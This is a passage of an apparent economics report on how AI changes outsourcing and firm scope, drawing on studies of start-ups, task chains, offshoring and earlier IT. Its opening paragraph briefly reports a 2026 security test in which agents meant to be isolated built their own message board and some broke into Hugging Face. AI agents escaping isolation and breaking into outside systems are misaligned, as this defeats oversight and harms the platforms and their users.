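AI agents' ability to coordinate seems to lag behind their competence. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost information or checked their work badly. Today's agents are much better, but in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI still attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Coordination can also help a firm grow only if the agents work towards the firm's goals, and they don't always do so. During a security test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation built their own message board, and some 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

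*The Headless Firm* predicts the opposite shift, towards small specialists, in fields where knowledge changes quickly. But it makes an exception for suppliers of AI models and computing power, because high training costs and large networks of users may let a few of them take most of the market.

### Depending on an AI vendor

A company that uses AI to take work back from a supplier may become dependent on an AI vendor instead. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes close links between chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and the products people use. New firms can invent applications, but they often run them on infrastructure supplied by a few established companies.

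Hold-up works as before, except that the buyer now makes the investment. Suppose a company spends $45,000 adapting its contract review to one vendor's AI system, which makes the arrangement worth $80,000. If none of that work carries over to a competing system, the vendor can raise its price at renewal until the company keeps only $40,000. That is less than the company spent, so it would have done better to stay with its lawyer. If work worth $10,000 carries over, the company keeps $45,000 and breaks even. If work worth $70,000 carries over, it keeps $75,000, and hold-up is a small risk.

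How far Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument carries over depends partly on who holds the records, because it concerns knowledge that a company can own once AI has made it explicit. If a company's instructions, corrections and past decisions sit in the vendor's system and cannot be exported, the vendor controls them in practice. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies property-rights theory to the power to let an AI agent act through an account, and treats this power as a form of control separate from owning a physical asset. Rules on data portability mostly cover transferring data or using standard interfaces, so a company could be free to download its invoices from an accounting platform but unable to have another vendor's agent pay them there.

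Competition between AI vendors limits their power over customers. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, note that a growing number of companies sell small language models that cost less than large ones. AI can also rewrite the connections between systems, which makes switching vendors cheaper. But keeping a second vendor ready has a fixed cost. If testing and maintaining a spare system costs $20,000 a year, it adds $200 per review for a company with 100 contracts and $2 per review for a law firm that handles 10,000. Specialist suppliers can therefore protect themselves from their AI vendors more cheaply than most clients can, which gives clients a reason to keep buying from them. No study has yet measured how often AI vendors use such power, so the size of this effect is a guess.

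### Fewer employees can mean more work in-house

Many people take falling headcount as a sign that firms are doing less. But a firm's headcount is the number of people it employs, while its scope is the range of work that it does itself. AI can reduce one and increase the other. One measure of scope is the share of a firm's sales that it adds itself, after subtracting what it pays to other firms. The table compares three invented start-ups, each with sales of $5 million:

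| | Ordinary start-up | Smaller staff, more work in-house | Smaller staff, more work bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Paid to AI vendors | $0 | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Paid to other suppliers | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $2.8 million |
| Share of sales it adds itself | 60% | 76% | 40% |

The two start-ups on the right both have 25% fewer employees than the ordinary one. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found the same gap between start-ups built around AI and other start-ups of the same industry and age. The AI-native firms had a larger share of engineers (by 13%) and smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers (by about 15% each). The two groups had similar valuations, so the AI-native firms were worth more per employee.

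According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the 25% gap comes from nearly 2,900 companies in the start-up programme Y Combinator, and the gap was 12% in a broader sample of companies with venture capital. These comparisons do not show that AI caused the difference, since founders who choose AI products may also prefer small teams. The AI-native firms' similar valuations may also partly reflect investors' enthusiasm for AI. These firms had flatter hierarchies, but that could mean either that engineers decide more for themselves or that founders direct them without managers in between. Only the second would support the prediction of more central control.

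Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, come closer to a causal estimate. They followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, with an average of 11 employees. Using each start-up's tasks just before ChatGPT appeared, they measured the share that generative AI could affect, then compared how employment changed at start-ups with high and low shares. A start-up whose tasks were all exposed cut employment by 8% relative to one with no exposure, mostly among junior staff. On average, 31% of a start-up's tasks were exposed, which implies a cut of about 2.5%. Output seems to have risen despite the smaller teams, since the more exposed start-ups contributed more code and were more likely to reach the top quarter in sales.

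New firms largely made up for the lost jobs. In the more exposed markets, Gupta and colleagues found 6% more start-ups, a 4% fall in their average size and almost no change in total employment. This is a move towards smaller firms, at least among start-ups. The employment figures don't show whether these start-ups outsourced more, because a firm that cut a junior programmer might have given the work to an AI model, a senior colleague or a freelancer.

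Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, reports that AI-native start-ups spend as much as ever or more, but that the money is moving from payroll to tokens, the units in which vendors charge for AI use. Measured by spending, these firms buy more from outsiders, but they may be doing more of the work themselves with a bought tool, and that is the measure of scope that matters for the make-or-buy decision.

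Among firms of all ages and sizes, AI has had little effect on headcount so far. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that most firms using AI used it to help people with their tasks, and that cuts in employment were rare (2%). Firms that had built AI into more of their business functions were more likely to have shrinking employment, so the overall effect may be small partly because most firms had changed little.

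### The growth of one-person businesses

If AI replaces much of what employees do, more people should be able to run a business alone. The number of such businesses is rising, but the trend began before generative AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025), the number of American businesses without employees grew by 2.7% a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with 1.1% for businesses with employees. Taxi and limousine services added nearly 122,000 of these businesses in 2023, which is little evidence of AI replacing office staff. Noahpinion lists legal reasons for the longer trend, including easier access to health insurance and tax changes that favour the self-employed.

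A change in method also affects figures for the largest one-person businesses. Until 2022, the Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain revenue had employees (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026, *The age of the solopreneur*). When it raised that limit, the count of high-earning solo businesses jumped.

More recent data fit better with an effect of AI. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that applications to start one-person businesses have risen by more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from businesses likely to hire have stayed flat. Industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services, accounted for nearly half of the growth. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), the economist Liya Palagashvili presented evidence that AI has helped increase the number of one-person businesses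 since 2024.

Most of these businesses are tiny. In 2023, businesses without employees took in about $1.8 trillion, less than 4% of the $50 trillion taken in by all 36.4 million American businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Data About Characteristics of Employer and Nonemployer Business* (2025). *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that 63% of the corporations formed through Stripe Atlas, a service for setting up companies, had a single founder in the second quarter of 2026. Among those formed in 2025, median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower than a year earlier, while revenue at the 90th percentile was 19% higher, so the gap between the best and the rest is growing.

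Teams still do better than solo founders among the top-ranked new products. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new digital products. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches. The share of solo founders rose most in fields that teams used to dominate, such as business software and financial technology, so AI seems to have replaced some co-founders. But 97% of solo products received no update within a year, up from 95.1%, and teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%. Teams of five or more gained the most. Kim and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that co-founders combine and AI cannot easily supply. Larger teams may also find it easier to gather votes.

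A business without employees can still outsource. *Not So Solo*, a report by the payroll company Gusto, estimates that American solo businesses pay contractors $72.3 billion a year, and that about a quarter of them spend more than 25% of their revenue this way. However, that total is only about 4% of the revenue of all businesses without employees, so most of them apparently buy little from contractors.

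The growth of one-person businesses also does not show how much larger companies outsource. The number of solo businesses rises when a consultant leaves a bank and sells the same analysis back to it, which is outsourcing, but it rises just as much when a programmer starts selling an app directly to the public, which involves no outsourcing.

### Are industries becoming more concentrated?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction about concentration has some support from the years before generative AI. They report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across American industries, the share of the four largest firms has grown by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown, more in sales than in staff.

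The first years of commercial AI followed the same pattern. Firooz and colleagues measure AI adoption by the share of job advertisements that list AI skills, and compare it with concentration among listed companies in nearly 90 industries. Between 2010 and 2018, the leading firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more in an industry where the share of these advertisements grew by one standard deviation more than average. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

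In their model, the change comes from a fixed cost of adopting AI. At first only large firms can afford it, and as AI gets cheaper they use more of it and take customers from smaller competitors. Once AI is cheap enough for smaller firms to adopt, they win some of those customers back. In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. About 18% of American firms do now, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further.

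Job advertisements may be a poor guide to recent adoption, because a firm that subscribes to an AI service does not need to hire AI specialists. Still, *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of organisations that use ChatGPT, found that the earliest adopters among listed American companies were larger than others and had more intangible assets, such as software and brands. It suggests that this head start could widen the gaps between firms even if they can all buy the same models.

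The models by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig and by Firooz and colleagues make opposite predictions because they describe different advantages of size. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a larger firm gains by directing more assets together, and better AI increases this advantage. In the model by Firooz and colleagues, a larger firm gains by spreading the cost of adoption, and this advantage shrinks as AI gets cheaper.

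A leading firm can increase its share of sales without making more of what it sells. Walmart linked its stores to its headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 it had a system that generated replenishment orders for each store and shared sales data with suppliers. Central managers replaced store managers in deciding what each store would stock, and they negotiated directly with manufacturers. Walmart became larger and more centralised while other firms continued to make the goods.

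## Which tasks can still be split off and bought separately?

Walmart could leave manufacturing to other firms because making a product is easy to separate from selling it. Office work often consists of small steps that depend on each other. Outsourcing one of them is worthwhile only if the supplier saves the firm more than it costs to hand the work over and get it back.

### Production as a set of tasks

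Economists usually study automation with task-based models, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. In these models, making a product requires a set of tasks, and each goes to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Imas and colleagues give an example with 100 tasks. A person produces 100 units an hour on any of them, while AI produces 200 on half of the tasks and 10 on the other half. Suppose the AI costs $20 an hour to run. It is then cheaper than a person on the tasks it does well if the wage is above $10 an hour, and on the rest only if the wage is above $200. At wages between $10 and $200, AI does the half it is good at and people do the other half.

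Such a model alone does not determine which firm employs the worker or owns the machine. Suppose AI calculates a company's payslips and a clerk handles the unusual cases. The company could employ the clerk and run the AI, or a payroll company could do both. The model gives both arrangements the same cost because the same worker and machine do the same tasks. Imas and colleagues prove the general point for an economy in which doubling every input doubles output. If two firms merge, nothing is lost, because their workers and machines can keep their old tasks. Nothing is lost either if a firm splits into smaller copies of itself. Predicting outsourcing therefore requires adding something to the model, such as transaction costs or a fixed cost.

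Fixed costs help explain whether a firm develops its own AI or rents it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a paper on partial automation, compares AI that one firm develops for itself with AI that a vendor sells to every firm with the same task. Suppose a system for reading invoices costs $500,000 to develop. A company with 2,000 invoices would pay $250 per invoice to develop its own, whereas a vendor with 1,000 such customers could recover the cost by charging 25 cents per invoice. The company would therefore rent the AI, even if its own clerk uses it.

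### The cost of doing a task at a distance

Splitting off a task has costs of its own. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, model these costs for offshoring. In their model, a task takes more labour abroad than at home, and the extra labour differs between tasks. It depends on how hard the task is to describe with rules, how much it matters that someone delivers it in person, and how hard the result is to send. A firm moves tasks abroad until the saving in wages on the next one no longer covers the extra labour:

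w = βt(I)w*

The wage at home is w and the wage abroad is w*. The last task worth moving is I, t(I) measures how hard that task is to do at a distance, and β falls as communications improve. The table uses invented numbers, with wages of $30 an hour at home and $10 abroad.

| Task | Hours needed abroad for one hour's work at home | Cost abroad | Cost abroad if β falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 1.3 | $13 | $10.40 |
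| Calculating payslips | 1.8 | $18 | $14.40 |
| Answering routine calls | 2.8 | $28 | $22.40 |
| Settling disputed invoices | 3.5 | $35 | $28 |
| Negotiating with a union | 6.0 | $60 | $48 |

At first the firm moves data entry, payslips and routine calls abroad. After communications improve, it also moves the handling of disputed invoices. If AI can then do an hour's worth of data entry for $5, it costs less than a worker abroad or at home, so the firm stops sending data entry abroad but doesn't hire anyone at home to do it.

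Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg leave out the make-or-buy decision by assuming that a task needs the same labour abroad whether the firm's own subsidiary or an outside supplier does it. They report that trade within firms, mostly between units of the same multinational, made up 47% of American imports in 2005, so much offshoring involves no outsourcing.

Still, the tasks that are easiest to do at a distance tend to be easy to outsource too. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg cite Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argue that rule-based tasks cause fewer misunderstandings, and Edward Leamer and Michael Storper, who add that headquarters can more easily check whether distant staff followed written instructions. A buyer can likewise write the rules into a contract and check the result against them. The study of routine work and local suppliers in the next section relies on a similar idea.

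The properties that make a task easy to outsource also make it easy to automate. Instructions clear enough for an outside supplier are often clear enough to turn into software, and a client who can check a supplier's work can also check a program's. How much skill a task takes is a poor guide to whether it can be outsourced or automated. Preparing a tax return takes more training than cleaning an office, but only the tax return can be done by a supplier abroad or by a computer.

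AI has also created new work that firms can buy separately. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), which covers cases in Europe, Africa and Latin America, finds that AI producers outsource and offshore data work, the human labour needed to build AI, much as other industries have done with their own work.

AI can also do work that nobody can fully describe. Chatterji and colleagues contrast AI with ordinary business software, which needs explicit rules. They use "machine tacit knowledge" to mean what an AI model has learned in a form that machines can use but people cannot read. Work that was hard to put into words used to be hard to outsource and hard to automate. AI makes it much easier to automate, but the firm still cannot specify it in a contract. Such tasks might therefore move from a firm's staff to its AI tools without ever being outsourced.

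### When AI does several steps in a row

In the models so far, the cost of a task doesn't depend on the tasks next to it, and Zhang and colleagues' volume threshold applies to one category of work at a time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead treats production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and either have a person check the result or pass it unchecked to the next AI step. In the paper, a chain is a run of AI steps that ends in a single check.

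If the check fails, the worker has AI try again. When one check takes 10 minutes and AI succeeds 90% of the time, each step takes 10/0.9, or about 11 minutes of human time on average. Three steps with separate checks take about 33 minutes. In a chain, the worker checks only the final result, but all three steps have to succeed, so the average time is 10/(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 14 minutes.

Chaining can give AI a step that a person does more cheaply. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps, measured in units of worker time:

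| Step | By hand | One check of AI's work | AI's success rate | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand (25) |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand (6) |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI with a check (4.4) |

Choosing the cheapest method for each step separately costs 35.4, while having AI do all three steps in a chain costs 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. AI therefore does the second step even though it fails 70% of the time.

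The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, the firm does everything by hand, at a cost of 28. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both with one check and the cost falls to about 24.

Demirer and colleagues also model what happens when work passes from one person to another. If a firm splits a job, it no longer pays a highly skilled worker's wage for the simple parts, but somebody has to explain the state of the work to the next person. This hand-off takes little effort at what they call a natural seam, such as a finished design or an approved specification, and much more partway through a task. They give the example of a professor who wipes the board between topics. A cleaner would do it for less, but finding and instructing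 one in the middle of a lecture would cost more than having the professor do it.

AI reduces the skill that a broad job requires, which favours joining tasks together, but it can also write the summaries and notes that go with a hand-off, which favours splitting tasks up. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

### A supplier in the middle of the chain

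Their paper is about dividing work inside one firm. They describe hand-off costs as the internal counterpart of transaction costs, but draw no conclusion about outsourcing. Applying the model to a supplier, as the next example does, is an inference.

Suppose a company processes a batch of invoices every week in four steps. It reads the figures, matches them to its orders, assigns each cost to the right account, and prepares the payments. Doing the third step by hand would cost $50 in staff time. A bookkeeping firm charges $25 for it, and the company spends another $10 sending the batch, answering questions and loading the results. Buying the step therefore saves $15 a week.

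Now the company adopts AI. Each check of the AI's work costs $12, however many steps it covers. For simplicity, assume that computing is free and that the AI always gets steps one, two and four right but assigns a batch to the right accounts 80% of the time.

If the bookkeeping firm keeps step three, the company checks the matched invoices before sending them out and checks the payments at the end. This costs $12 + $25 + $10 + $12, or $59. If AI does all four steps, one check is enough, and repeating it after failures brings the average cost to $12/0.8, or $15.

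Without step three, the AI would still need one $12 check, so step three adds only $3 to the cost of the chain. A supplier could therefore save the company at most $3, but using one adds $10 for the handover and $12 for a second check. The company should bring step three back in-house even if the bookkeeping firm would do it for free.

The result depends on how reliable AI is at step three:

| AI's success rate at step three | AI does all four steps | Supplier does step three for $25 | Supplier does step three for $5 |
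|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $15 | $59 | $39 |
| 50% | $24 | $59 | $39 |
| 30% | $40 | $59 | $39 |
| 15% | $80 | $59 | $39 |

At a success rate of 30%, using AI for step three alone would cost $40, more than the $35 for the supplier and the handover. A manager who compares costs step by step would keep the supplier, although the whole process would be $19 cheaper without it. At a price of $25, the supplier loses the work once AI succeeds more than about 20% of the time. If the supplier also uses AI and cuts its price to $5, it can keep the work until AI's success rate reaches about 31%.

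In the model of Demirer and colleagues, better AI may save a firm little until it can reliably handle a longer chain of tasks, at which point the firm reorganises the work. A supplier's orders could therefore hold steady through several improvements in AI and then suddenly stop.

### How a supplier could keep the work

The example assumes that a final check catches every mistake. In bookkeeping it might not, because a payment can be correct even when the cost is recorded in the wrong account. If the company has to check the accounts separately, a supplier that charges $25 keeps the work until AI succeeds about 26% of the time, and one that charges $5 keeps it until about 44%. Demirer and colleagues note that a small extra checking cost for each step would weaken the case for chains without removing it.

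A chain can also run through a supplier. Suppose the bookkeeping firm offers an AI agent that the company's system can call automatically. The firm charges $5, the connection costs $1 per batch, and the agent succeeds 95% of the time because the firm has tested it on many clients' accounts. If one check at the end is still enough, the total is 12/0.95 + 6, or about $18.60. That is cheaper than doing everything in-house unless the company's own AI succeeds at least 64% of the time. Cheap connections like those *The Headless Firm* describes would therefore help specialists even in the middle of a workflow. But the company has to accept the agent's output without a separate check, so it needs to trust the supplier or have the supplier promise to pay for mistakes.

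The company can also outsource all four steps. Suppose running its own AI system for invoices costs $1,000 a year. With 52 batches a year, doing the work in-house costs $15 a batch plus about $19 for the system, or about $34. If the bookkeeping firm takes the whole process for $20 and the handover still costs $10, buying costs $30. The company would need about 67 batches a year to justify its own system. Chaining weakens the case for buying one step in the middle of a process, but it may lead a small company to outsource more steps than before.

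There is evidence on chains of AI steps, but none of it concerns suppliers. Demirer and colleagues combined a database of American occupations with Anthropic's 2025 data on the tasks people used Claude for. They had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order, and also used a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. AI steps were next to each other more often than chance would produce, but long chains were rare. The average run was 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes.

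A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was too. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within similar occupations or kinds of work. AI use was lower in business processes where the AI-suitable steps were scattered, but there was no measurable difference for occupations. These associations do not show that using AI for one step caused a firm to use it for the next.

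The usage data are also old for this field. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since the first chat assistants towards agents that carry out tasks from start to finish. Chains are probably longer now, but nobody has repeated the measurement with newer data.

### Will routine knowledge work return to richer countries?

A chain can also make offshoring more expensive, since work sent abroad in the middle of a process needs the same handover and extra check. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, study offshoring by extending their model of routine workers and problem solvers to two regions. Before AI, people in the richer region specialise in solving hard problems and people in the poorer region do routine knowledge work. *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026), an article from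 IESE, the business school where both economists teach, gives the classic example of companies with call centres in India or the Philippines and research laboratories in the United States.

The AI agents in this version are autonomous and, as before, all have the same level of knowledge, whereas offshoring gives firms access to people with many different levels of knowledge. Ide and Talamàs assume that all the computing power is in the richer region because most of it is in advanced economies today.

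If AI has only a routine worker's knowledge, routine work moves back to the richer region, where AI agents do it on that region's computers. The most knowledgeable people in the poorer region turn to solving problems, and the richer region's net exports of problem solving fall. If the shift is large enough, the poorer region may start to export problem solving. Machines do most of the work that returns, so closing a call centre in Manila need not create jobs in Ohio.

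Offshoring grows if AI is sophisticated, meaning it has the knowledge of a problem solver. The richer region then has many more solvers, human and artificial, and needs more people to do routine work and bring them problems. If one expert can support eight call-centre workers, a company that adds AI able to do the work of five experts can support 40 more workers, and it has a reason to hire them where wages are low. This holds only while people are cheaper than AI for the routine calls.

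These results come from a theoretical model, without data on actual trade. The model also assumes that AI has a single level of knowledge, whereas the tests on accounting and research work showed that real systems are better at some tasks than others. The same AI system could therefore lead firms to bring one kind of work home and send more of another kind abroad. The location of computing power also matters, because some of the routine work that AI does could stay in the poorer region if it built its own data centres.

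Ide and Talamàs find that a worldwide rule limiting AI to giving advice would favour less skilled workers, as in their earlier model. If only the poorer region banned autonomous AI, its less skilled workers would gain little and its most knowledgeable people would lose.

None of this settles whether firms will outsource less, because the model follows work between regions and leaves out who owns the unit that does it. An American bank could respond to AI in several ways:

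| What the bank does | Offshoring | Outsourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Closes its own call centre in Manila and pays an American AI vendor to answer the calls | Falls | Rises |
| Ends a contract with a Philippine supplier and has its American staff answer calls with AI | Falls | Falls |
| Ends a contract with an American supplier and opens its own centre in Manila, where AI advises the staff | Rises | Falls |
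| Moves calls from its American staff to a Philippine supplier that uses AI | Rises | Rises |

Service exports from India or the Philippines, which a later section examines, could therefore fall whether the companies that used to buy them outsource more or less.

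## What did earlier information technology do to outsourcing?

*Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986) predicted that computers would lead companies to buy more from each other and do less themselves. It summarized the argument, and the full article followed in 1987.

Malone and colleagues divided the cost of a task into production costs, for doing the work, and coordination costs, for arranging it. An outside supplier usually has lower production costs because it spreads its staff and equipment over many clients. But buying from a supplier has higher coordination costs, since the buyer has to gather information about suppliers and guard against dishonest ones. Computers reduce coordination costs both inside firms and between them by making it cheaper to communicate and process information. Malone and colleagues expected outsourcing to benefit more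 than in-house work, because high coordination costs are its main disadvantage.

Suppose a company can do its bookkeeping in-house for $100,000 a year plus $10,000 for coordination, or buy it for $80,000 plus $40,000 for coordination. Doing it in-house is cheaper, at $110,000 against $120,000. If computers halve both coordination costs, the totals become $105,000 in-house and $100,000 outside, so the company should outsource. Halving both kinds of cost changed nothing in the earlier example of Coase's rule only because every task there cost the same to perform inside and outside the firm.

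Malone and colleagues made an exception for products that are customised for one buyer and complex to describe, where they expected companies to use computers to tie design and manufacturing more closely together. Their forecast covered more than the firm boundary, because they counted a buyer with a single supplier as a "hierarchy" even if the two were separate firms. A carmaker that shares its design files with one outside parts maker is outsourcing, but they would classify the arrangement as a hierarchy.

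Malone and colleagues' main example was airline booking. After computerised reservation systems arrived, the share of bookings made through travel agents doubled from 35% to 70%, so outside firms took over work that airlines' own sales departments had done. The airlines that owned these systems also used them to steer buyers. United Airlines' system let agents book only United flights, and American Airlines' system listed every airline but put American's flights at the top. Competitors and the regulator eventually forced both to remove the bias. Malone and colleagues expected such bias to disappear in other industries too, which is some reassurance for anyone worried that AI platforms will favour their own products. They also imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would choose a flight by the traveller's own rules.

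Malone, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues tested the forecast in their 1994 paper *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* They found that average firm size in American industries fell after they invested in information technology, and fell most two to three years later. This fits the forecast, but average size can also fall because machines replace staff or because many small firms open. More recently, as an earlier section noted, the firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown.

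Teresa Fort's 2017 study of American firms looked at purchases directly and found that firms using communication technology were more likely to pay other companies to carry out steps of their manufacturing, especially suppliers in the United States. *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing* (Bergeaud, Mazet-Sonilhac and colleagues, 2021) cites this as evidence that technology lowers coordination costs. It also provides a stronger test, because the technology it studies reached different places at different times.

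### Broadband in France

Between 1999 and 2007, the telephone company France Télécom brought broadband internet to French towns by upgrading their local telephone exchanges. It began with the largest cities, then hurried to meet a pledge to cover 90% of the population by the end of 2005. The share of towns with broadband rose from 2% in 2000 to 80% by the end of 2005. Bergeaud and colleagues argue that the order in which towns got broadband depended mainly on population density and not on which local economies were about to grow.

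The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. They compared towns that had just received broadband with towns in the same administrative department that were still waiting for it, and allowed for differences in density. Outsourcing had followed similar trends in both groups before broadband arrived, so it is reasonable to attribute the later gap to broadband.

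Five years after a town received broadband, its firms spent about €2.50 more on outsourcing for every €100 they paid in wages, an increase of 9%. Within workplaces that existed throughout, the increase was only about 3%, which could be due to chance. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from new firms, which outsourced more from the start than the firms that closed. The spending data exclude firms with annual sales below about €700,000.

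Firms also employed a narrower range of occupations. To measure this, Bergeaud and colleagues squared each occupation's share of a workplace's wages and added the results. A workplace that spends half its wages on clerks and half on drivers scores 0.5, and one that spends 80% on clerks and 20% on drivers scores 0.68. Broadband raised the average score by just under 2%. The effect was small, but it was as large in existing workplaces as in whole towns, so firms changed the mix of occupations they employed.

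Between 1997 and 2007, the share of French cleaners, security guards, drivers and logistics workers employed by firms specialising in those services rose from 30% to 53%. The share of IT specialists and consultants in specialist firms rose from 17% to 27%. Broadband explains only part of these increases. In the average town, it raised the share of workers employed by IT and consulting firms by about 16%, from 1.7% to roughly 2%.

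Broadband also cannot explain most of the national rise in outsourcing spending. Spending grew from €38 to €44 for every €100 of wages between 1997 and 2000, when about three-quarters of workers were still in places without broadband. It then stayed level while broadband spread to nearly everyone. The estimates do show that towns with broadband outsourced more than they would have without it.

Lower transaction costs are one possible reason for the effect. Bergeaud and colleagues model another, based on their finding that broadband made firms more productive. In the model, a more productive firm wants more workers and must raise pay to attract them, but it can buy more services from contractors at the going price. It therefore outsources a larger share of its work even if suppliers are no easier to deal with. The published version, by Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues (2025), reports that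 workers in low-skill occupations lost pay when firms outsourced their jobs, while those in high-skill occupations gained. The losses suggest that firms outsourced low-skill work partly to save on wages, but they do not show how much of the total effect this motive explains. If AI makes firms more productive, the same motive could lead them to outsource more.

### On-board computers in American trucks

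A company with goods to move can use its own trucks or hire a trucking firm. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied how computers in the cab changed this choice in the United States. Two devices spread after 1987. A trip recorder logs speed, fuel use and when the engine is on, and the company reads the log when the truck returns. A tracking system can do this too, but it also reports where the truck is at any moment and lets the dispatcher and driver exchange messages. Trip recorders improve monitoring, while tracking systems also improve coordination, so comparing them separates the two effects.

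Monitoring matters most when drivers do more than drive. A driver who delivers food to shops may also unload, sort and store the boxes. A driver who spends too long on the boxes can speed to make up the time, and the arrival times will look normal. Companies tended to use their own fleets for this work, partly because a contract cannot cover every change of schedule, while a company that owns the truck can tell the driver to wait at the loading dock. Trip recorders show how much of the day the driver spent driving, which makes an in-house fleet easier to manage.

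Coordination matters most for the journey home. Few companies have goods to send both ways, so somebody has to find another customer to fill the truck on the way back. Trucking firms are good at this because they know many customers and keep the profit from a good match. A tracking system increases trucking firms' advantage by showing the dispatcher when and where each truck will be free.

Baker and Hubbard used government surveys of tens of thousands of tractor-trailers in 1987, 1992 and 1997. They sorted the trucks into 2,773 narrow groups, such as trucks from New Jersey that carried chemicals long distances in tankers, and compared the spread of each device with the change in ownership. Their estimates imply the following changes:

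| Change in 20% of a group's trucks | Effect on the share of trucks in companies' own fleets |
|---|---|
| From no computer to a trip recorder | Rises by about 2 percentage points |
| From a trip recorder to a tracking system | Falls by about 3 points |
| From no computer to a tracking system | Falls by about 1 point |

The differences between types of cargo support this explanation. For food and mixed cargo, which drivers often unload, equipping 20% more of the trucks with trip recorders raised the share of in-house fleets by about 3 points. For raw materials and bulky goods, which drivers rarely handle, the recorders made almost no difference.

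Across the industry, companies' own fleets accounted for 50.1% of tractor-trailers in 1987, 54.6% in 1992 and 51.7% in 1997. Nearly half of the on-board computers installed from 1987 to 1992 were trip recorders, while tracking systems accounted for all of the net growth from 1992 to 1997. By the simpler of two estimates, on-board computers caused about 1 percentage point of the 2.9-point fall after 1992. The other estimate is much larger but imprecise. Baker and Hubbard conclude that the computers led companies to outsource more trucking in the 1990s, but they are unsure how much more.

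Companies chose which trucks to equip, so the groups that adopted a device may have been changing in other ways. Baker and Hubbard therefore also used differences in adoption that came from outside causes, such as how often trucks crossed state lines, since the computers simplify fuel-tax records. They still found that tracking systems moved work to outside trucking firms, but they could not reliably separate the effect of monitoring from that of coordination.

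Trucking firms also face a make-or-buy decision. They can employ drivers for trucks they own or hire self-employed drivers who bring a truck. A companion study, *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard 2004), explains the choice with property-rights theory. Drivers who own their trucks have a reason to treat them gently, but they can refuse a return load the dispatcher has found. A trip recorder lets the firm check how its employees drive, so it has less need to hire drivers who own their trucks.

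The share of trucks owned by their drivers fell by about 30% between 1987 and 1992, and Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall to on-board computers. Trucks with trip recorders also used less fuel. On long journeys, employed drivers with recorders got about 0.29 more miles per gallon than those without, and self-employed drivers about 0.13 more. A recorder helps mechanics maintain any truck, so the extra 0.16 for employees suggests that they drove more carefully when the firm could check. At 100,000 miles a year and $1 a gallon, that extra 0.16 saved about $620, more than the $500 cost of a trip recorder. However, the difference between employed and self-employed drivers is only weakly significant, because few self-employed drivers had recorders.

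AI can do the jobs of both devices. A company can use it to check how its own staff handle customer calls, which makes in-house work easier to manage, as trip recorders did. A call-centre supplier can use it to predict each client's busy hours and share staff among clients, which gives it the kind of advantage that trucking firms gained from tracking.

### Small suppliers of routine work

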